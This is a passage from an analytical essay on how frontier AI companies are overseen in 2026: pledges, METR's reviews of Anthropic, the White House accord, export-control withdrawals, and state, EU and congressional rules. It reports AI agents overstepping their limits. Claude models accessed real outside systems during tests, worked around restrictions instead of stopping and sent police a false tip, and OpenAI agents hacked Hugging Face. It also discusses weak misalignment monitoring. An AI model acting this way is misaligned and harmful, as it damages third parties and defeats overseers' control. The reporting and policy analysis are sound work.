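The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores it reports for individual companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no models that generate either and mostly passed by default. The other eight averaged 84%.

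These scores measure what companies publish, which may differ from what they do. A company with excellent security could score zero because it didn't publish its security measures. Other scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

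The study can't show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no scores from before the companies signed and none for companies that didn't sign. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum therefore doesn't seem to have attracted the worst performers, unlike the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members polluted more than comparable companies. But the Forum's members are mostly rich companies that can afford to write long safety documents. Wang and colleagues' main criticism was that nobody had set up a way to check whether the companies kept their promises.

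The leading companies did worse in a later rating. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an expert panel's grades for eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI that people can't control. The institute has called for a halt to the most advanced AI development, so it isn't a neutral judge, though its panel graded the companies on published criteria.

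### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has seen documents that the public hasn't. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the danger that some AI agents inside the companies might start working against their developers' wishes. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.

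METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and has tended to accept their conclusions while criticising the evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a staff survey that METR (2026) thought too small and poorly framed, and in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research.

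Anthropic's next risk report, a 186-page document published in August, raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which act on goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

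This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. The finding is still only briefly reassuring, because a company that exists to make its models more capable can't rely for long on those models being too weak to do much damage.

On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which its staff saw extensive internal data. Most of the staff who worked on it judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research was probably the main reason.

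Doubling is also the threshold in Anthropic's policy, so small differences in wording mattered. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

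Nobody can measure the pace of research accurately enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in documents for a stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

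Readers outside the company can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed-up, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason if the information would speed up a dangerous race, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so the public at least knows that important evidence is missing. The nuclear industry's inspectors, by comparison, keep their grades for reactors secret.

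### How independent is METR?

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". From October 15, six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, could use the company's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and Anthropic gave up any veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

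Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with such ties might have to refuse an audit. METR has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of these companies' employees.

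METR's reviews suggest that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, so the criticism that it is too friendly is weaker than the criticism that it has no power. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, who warned that outside tests could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix what the testers found. METR can publish a critical review but can't stop a training run, whereas the private inspectors of American reactors were backed by a federal regulator that could close a stubborn company's plant.

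### Accidents and how they came out

In the summer of 2026 the public learned that AI agents had caused the kind of incident the frameworks were supposed to prevent. On July 30 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems in three incidents. Claude was taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner and had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a mistake in the set-up, it attacked real systems.

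Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, including those of a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the missing records in August while gathering material for METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It probably wouldn't have found the fourth case so soon if an outsider hadn't asked for the records.

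The company didn't cause every accident alone. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time. Like the US Army, which posted anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories, the institute was part of the state and still wasn't careful enough.

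On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had reported its own models' misbehaviour and accepted an inconvenience, which counts in favour of self-regulation. But the disclosure came late for some of those affected. Fortune reported that in July a Claude model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

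Anthropic also gave different explanations to different audiences. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on the models themselves, which had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. But Anthropic had written to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty set-up rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter.

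A less visible failure involved biological weapons. Anthropic's policy depends heavily on classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous requests and answers. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a gap in these filters that it had not noticed for eleven months. No outsider had the job of checking the filters every day, so the public learned of the gap only because Anthropic chose to report it.

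OpenAI had the most serious incident. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) recounts how hundreds of the company's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI staff reportedly gave warnings beforehand that went unheeded. If so, OpenAI had the same problem as the US Public Health Service, where Peter Buxtun complained for years about the Tuskegee study to people who could have ended it. Employees may see a danger early, but their warnings help only if someone with the power to act listens.

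METR, an outside group, investigated the incident afterwards. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) described it and similar risks across the industry. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August and was about to join METR, thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's.

### Six weeks, or two to three days

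Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, describes the clearest case of a company holding back. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

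The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than a tenth of its length. One company's pause doesn't stop its rivals, and Anthropic was continuing its smaller-scale research. The estimate comes from a model of a very uncertain process and could be wrong by a lot, but it would have to be ten times too low for the delay to postpone those capabilities by even three weeks.

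A pause can still be useful if the company uses the time well. Six more weeks of security work might prevent a theft, even if the pause doesn't change when dangerous models arrive. The delay is also evidence that a leading company will sometimes accept a commercial cost that no law requires. But Anthropic chose the length itself and can end the delay when it likes. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 did so for seven months, and nearly everyone in the field joined them.

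### What companies say in their defence

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list and Amodei's long reply. Calvin's reasons included the weakened promise to pause, the letter to Congress, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, and that this framework had no binding rules on models the company uses internally.

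Amodei conceded that the company had handled some of these matters badly, including the letter, and defended the changes to its policy as necessary for flexibility. He mainly argued that Anthropic had done many things for safety that cost it money. It had put strict biological filters on its models, delayed releasing Mythos, supported a California safety law when that was politically risky, and refused to sell to Chinese companies. He called the strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for everyone. He said that in his experience this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

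Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticises Anthropic, accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks the company had to make several of them for other reasons. He considers its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

Benton's criticism goes further because it would apply even to a company with entirely sincere leaders. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, since falling behind is too damaging. A company that must stay at the frontier to have any influence can always find a reason to keep going, and its rivals can use the same reasoning. Amodei's examples are real sacrifices, but Anthropic did not give up its place in the race in any of them. Similarly, in the earlier example of the selfish laboratory, conscience was more effective when the precaution was a small burden compared with the project.

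Anthropic partly agrees with its critics here. In the policy that removed its promise to pause, it says the best way to carry out its stricter recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge their arguments for safety.

A university virologist feels some of the same pressure, because she wants to publish before her rivals and win her next grant. But she doesn't have to sell the virus to pay for the laboratory, and her university can survive if another university publishes first. Calvin's list included Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. If it paused for a year, it would have to keep paying for much of that computing power while its customers moved to competitors' newer models.

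## Who should oversee frontier AI: voluntary accords, an industry body or licences

A frontier company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, so some companies have asked for rules that would bind everyone. The idea of licensing their models dates from 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested it to a Senate committee. By early December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed a law on frontier AI. The United States had a voluntary accord, a few state laws, and a federal testing scheme that was officially voluntary but less so in practice.

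### The accord of September 29

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls.

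The company first has to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and after a summer of hacking incidents it also calls for controls to keep models out of other people's systems. An internal team must make sure the monitoring works and someone fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports.

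Under this arrangement, only the company itself can stop a model. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A broken promise might still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

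The auditor's task is also rather narrow, since an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls were working as intended even if they were designed to do very little. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much the same weakness after 2005, when auditors certified members' management systems but emissions didn't measurably fall.

Each AI company also picks its own auditor, so it could shop around for a lenient one. In the same way, the investigators who sent a fake medical study to three review boards needed only one lenient board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, a question nobody has yet answered. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer.

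In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31 each company must form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls.

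According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover, and that a company faces no clear penalty for missing a date.

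The December deadline applies only to hiring an auditor. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and get its first report in 2028 without missing any date announced so far. Still, the deadline makes this commitment easier to check than the undated promises companies made to the White House in 2023, because anyone will be able to ask on January 1 whether all six companies have an auditor.

### An industry body with no regulator behind it

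Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which could answer Desai's question, but the body may not exist by the date when the companies have to hire their auditors.

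The founders modelled the AI body on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation. But a federal regulator approves most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that leaves has to stop dealing with the public. The AI body would have no government oversight, nobody has said how it would enforce its standards, and OpenAI could carry on selling ChatGPT even if the body expelled it.

The three companies initially wanted federal oversight. According to the same report, they changed the plan when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without federal oversight, they may also be more exposed to lawsuits, because large competitors that agree to delay their products can be sued under competition law even if they meant to protect the public. A government mandate would give them some protection.

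The industry body could still do some good, mainly because these companies now suffer for each other's accidents. The White House called in all six after a summer in which OpenAI had the worst incident. American electricity companies were in a similar position after Three Mile Island, but a federal regulator backed their inspectors.

### A voluntary scheme and two withdrawn models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Companies can choose whether to take part, Newsday (2026) reported. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been his AI adviser.

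The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October 2026 Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published an analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which treats the result as licensing in practice.

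A company that has seen the government take a rival's best models off the market has a strong reason to volunteer for testing. In early August the White House went over a finished testing framework with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Goryachev (2026) reports in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release and that the threshold for submitting one is classified. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also leads evaluations of early models from Google, Microsoft and xAI under a separate agreement, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

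This system carries far harsher penalties than anything in the accord, because wilfully breaking American export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. Yet it lacks most of what makes a licence fair to the applicant. Under Australia's Gene Technology Act, the virologist knows what she has to prove and when the regulator must decide, and she can appeal. An AI company is subject to a secret threshold and a power that Congress created to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from foreign rivals. The public knows even less. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

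The Dutch government also used export law on research when it made Ron Fouchier apply for a licence to publish his bird flu paper. In both cases officials used the power they had because no law covered the danger that worried them. An emergency may justify doing this once, but a rule that companies have to guess at is a poor way to make them take precautions.

### What state and European law requires

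California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be badly hurt. They may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

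Nobody needs California's permission to train or release a model. The state's law resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency approves each company's rules first. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less, as a critic says Anthropic did in the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law.

The computing threshold will also become outdated. If a company triples the efficiency of its methods in a year, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations will need only a third as many and will fall below the threshold. A state department must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

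*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that New York and Illinois have also passed laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

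The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, although developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can examine a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

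| | What triggers it | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September accord | Training or deploying frontier models | The company; its chosen auditor checks the controls | The company | None announced |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Release of a member's model | Not settled, though it would certify auditors | Not settled | Not settled |
| June order | A company submits a model before release | The government | Nobody under the order; the Commerce Department through export controls | None under the order; prison for breaking export controls |
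| SB 53 | 10^26 operations and, for most duties, $500 million in revenue | The company | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Usually 10^25 operations | The company, and the Commission if it chooses | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

The EU Act lets a company release a model without waiting for approval, so it is not a licensing law either. But it is the only arrangement in the table that combines published duties with a public body clearly empowered by law to withdraw a model because of its risks.

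### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for a federal law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. By contrast, a June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have blocked state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

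| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent organisations |
| What a model needs before release | The regulator's approval | To meet federal safety standards | No binding federal standard, but the government can block it |

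Only the MONITOR Act is statutory licensing in the full sense. Under the other two, the government can stop a model but has to act to do so. This difference decides who benefits from doubt. Under a licensing law like Australia's, an applicant with weak evidence has to wait, whereas if the government must show that a model is dangerous, weak evidence favours release. METR's reviews of Anthropic found that outsiders often can't be confident either way, so the burden of proof could settle many of the hardest cases.

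Requiring approval before release also has a drawback, because a regulator short of staff could take months to get to a harmless model. Researchers waited more than a year for approval to put human DNA into cow eggs, and AI companies may release several models in that time.

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) dates the outline to November 19, and a fuller discussion draft followed. Hashim and colleagues single out a provision that would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much it puts into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other proposal deals so directly with the threshold that Anthropic says it has met.

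Most of the draft's provisions wouldn't take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. If models keep improving at twice their earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years did before. Some delay is hard to avoid because CAISI would need time to hire evaluators who understand the models, and the companies can pay them much more. The emergency power is therefore probably the most important part of the bill in the short run.

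The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Courts now have to apply older laws. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack under a California computer fraud statute. Liability should work better for a rich AI company than for the small laboratory in the earlier example, which could pay only 2% of the damage it caused. It would still fail in a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the company.

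None of the three bills is close to becoming law, and Celeste Maloy is the only Republican among their sponsors. The bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats take control of Congress that month, but Trump could veto a bill, and he still opposed AI legislation when he signed the accord.

### Models that never leave the company

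A licence at release resembles the product licence described at the start, which comes long after researchers have made the organism. A check just before release is early enough to guard against some dangers. For example, a model can't help thousands of strangers design a biological weapon until a company lets them use it.

Other dangers arise before a model is released. Most of the accidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests or internal use. An unreleased model can also be stolen, or it can speed up the company's own research. Anthropic announced a threshold in November to address this second danger. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, starts using it for AI research straight away and applies to release it in June. If the model doubled the pace of research, the company would have made ten months' ordinary progress in those five months and might already have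 a stronger successor.

A release licence could even make this worse. A company that expected a refusal or a long wait could keep its best model to itself and profit from the research the model produced. The public would then know less about the most capable models than it does now, when companies publish test results at launch.

Existing rules only partly cover internal use. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The June order's 30-day window depends on a planned release. The accord covers training but leaves each company to decide how to respond to any problems it finds.

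The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model before the company deployed it internally. That closes the gap in principle, but the law would need to define deployment, because developers make many versions of a model during training and constantly try them out. A regulator would be overwhelmed if it had to approve every version, but could miss months of use if it looked only at the finished model.

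It may be more practical to license the company and keep inspectors inside it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes examiners modelled on the federal officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and notes that the Pentagon also stations staff in its contractors' factories while they build weapons. The examiners would enforce a public scale of hazard levels, with stronger safeguards at each higher level, much as the biologists at Asilomar matched containment to estimated risk. The scale would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and officials would test it against real incidents.

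Resident examiners wouldn't need a precise definition of deployment to notice that a company had handed its research to a new model. But they could become too friendly with the people they work beside, as critics already say METR's staff have. They would also need the power to halt the work, or at least a regulator who would halt it when they asked. A licence at release would still help catch misuse, but alone it would probably miss the danger that now most worries frontier companies.

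### What the companies are asking for

According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that OpenAI would slow down, and called for national and international standards. After signing the accord, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Anthropic has asked for federal and state legislation since June, and in October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it.

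Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test a company's models periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing a test. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws.

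A regulator could struggle to show that harm was "imminent". A model that gives good advice on making a pathogen may be extremely dangerous even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. The draft would also let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. That removes the most obvious pressure on evaluators, but they might still worry that an unfavourable result would lose them next year's contract.

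Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The June episode supports him, since the Commerce Department withdrew two of Anthropic's models without having to meet a test like the draft's. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", and the company could fairly say that a public test, even a high one, is better than an export order without warning. But it could have asked for a public test that was easier for the government to meet.

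### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks distrusts these requests for a different reason. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He thinks the company exaggerates the dangers so that governments will pass rules that hurt start-ups. CGTN (2026) cites reports that he called Trump to warn that the draft order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. He had recently written that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America".

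Stigler's theory gives the accusation some support, because established firms often benefit from rules that keep competitors out. But the laws so far don't fit the accusation well. California exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most duties, and training a frontier model costs so much that few start-ups would try. Sacks and Hashim also can't both be entirely right about Anthropic's draft, because a bill that hardly ever lets the government block a model won't burden small companies much.

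The warning applies better to the planned Standards Authority. Three of the largest developers would write the tests and certify the auditors, and they could choose standards that they already met but that newcomers would find expensive to meet. Capture can also weaken rules. The review period in the June order fell from 90 days to 30 after the industry and a venture capitalist objected, which is the kind of private influence Stigler described.

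Sacks's argument about competition with China is stronger. An American licence wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory, just as British embryo law doesn't bind anyone in Shenzhen. Twenty-one countries and the EU issued a joint statement in September calling for international oversight of frontier AI, but that is far short of a treaty. Even so, delaying a model's release would harm America's position less than he suggests, because the company could keep using the model for research while sales were delayed. Limiting internal use would do more harm, but the most serious risks seem to require it.

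### Self-regulation or a regulator the president controls

Trump gave a practical reason for leaving oversight to the companies, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex. Polanyi would have sympathised, but METR and the UK AI Security Institute already do a good deal of outside testing. The main obstacle has been access to the models, which a law could require companies to give.

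In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Londono (2026) sees the accord as in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard for self-regulation. But he thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. His cautious approval is reasonable if the accord is a first step, since company audits could produce evidence that a later regulator would need.

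Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, has long criticised letting technology companies write their own rules. In 2020 he and two colleagues proposed a federal agency for digital platforms that would develop codes of conduct with the industry and then enforce them, which is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also says Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. Unlike social media companies, several AI companies are publicly asking for regulation. But some promises in the companies' own frameworks have already weakened when they became expensive to keep.

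Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is wary of a regulator that the White House controls and prefers independent standards. An administration that can block any model could use that power to punish a company it disliked or help one it favoured, and if the threshold is classified, outsiders would find it hard to tell. That risk exists whether or not this happened in June.

The three bills don't seem to solve this problem, because all of them place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. This arrangement is closer to Britain's Home Office, which licenses animal experiments, than to Australia's independent gene technology regulator. A separate commission would help, but perhaps less than it once would have. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had designed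 to be independent.

Independent standards would make interference easier to see. If a body outside the companies and the White House published the tests, a regulator would have to explain why it had blocked a model that passed or approved one that failed. The planned Standards Authority wouldn't be independent while the companies ran it. FINRA gives most of its board seats to people from outside the industry, and the Authority's founders could do the same without waiting for Congress.
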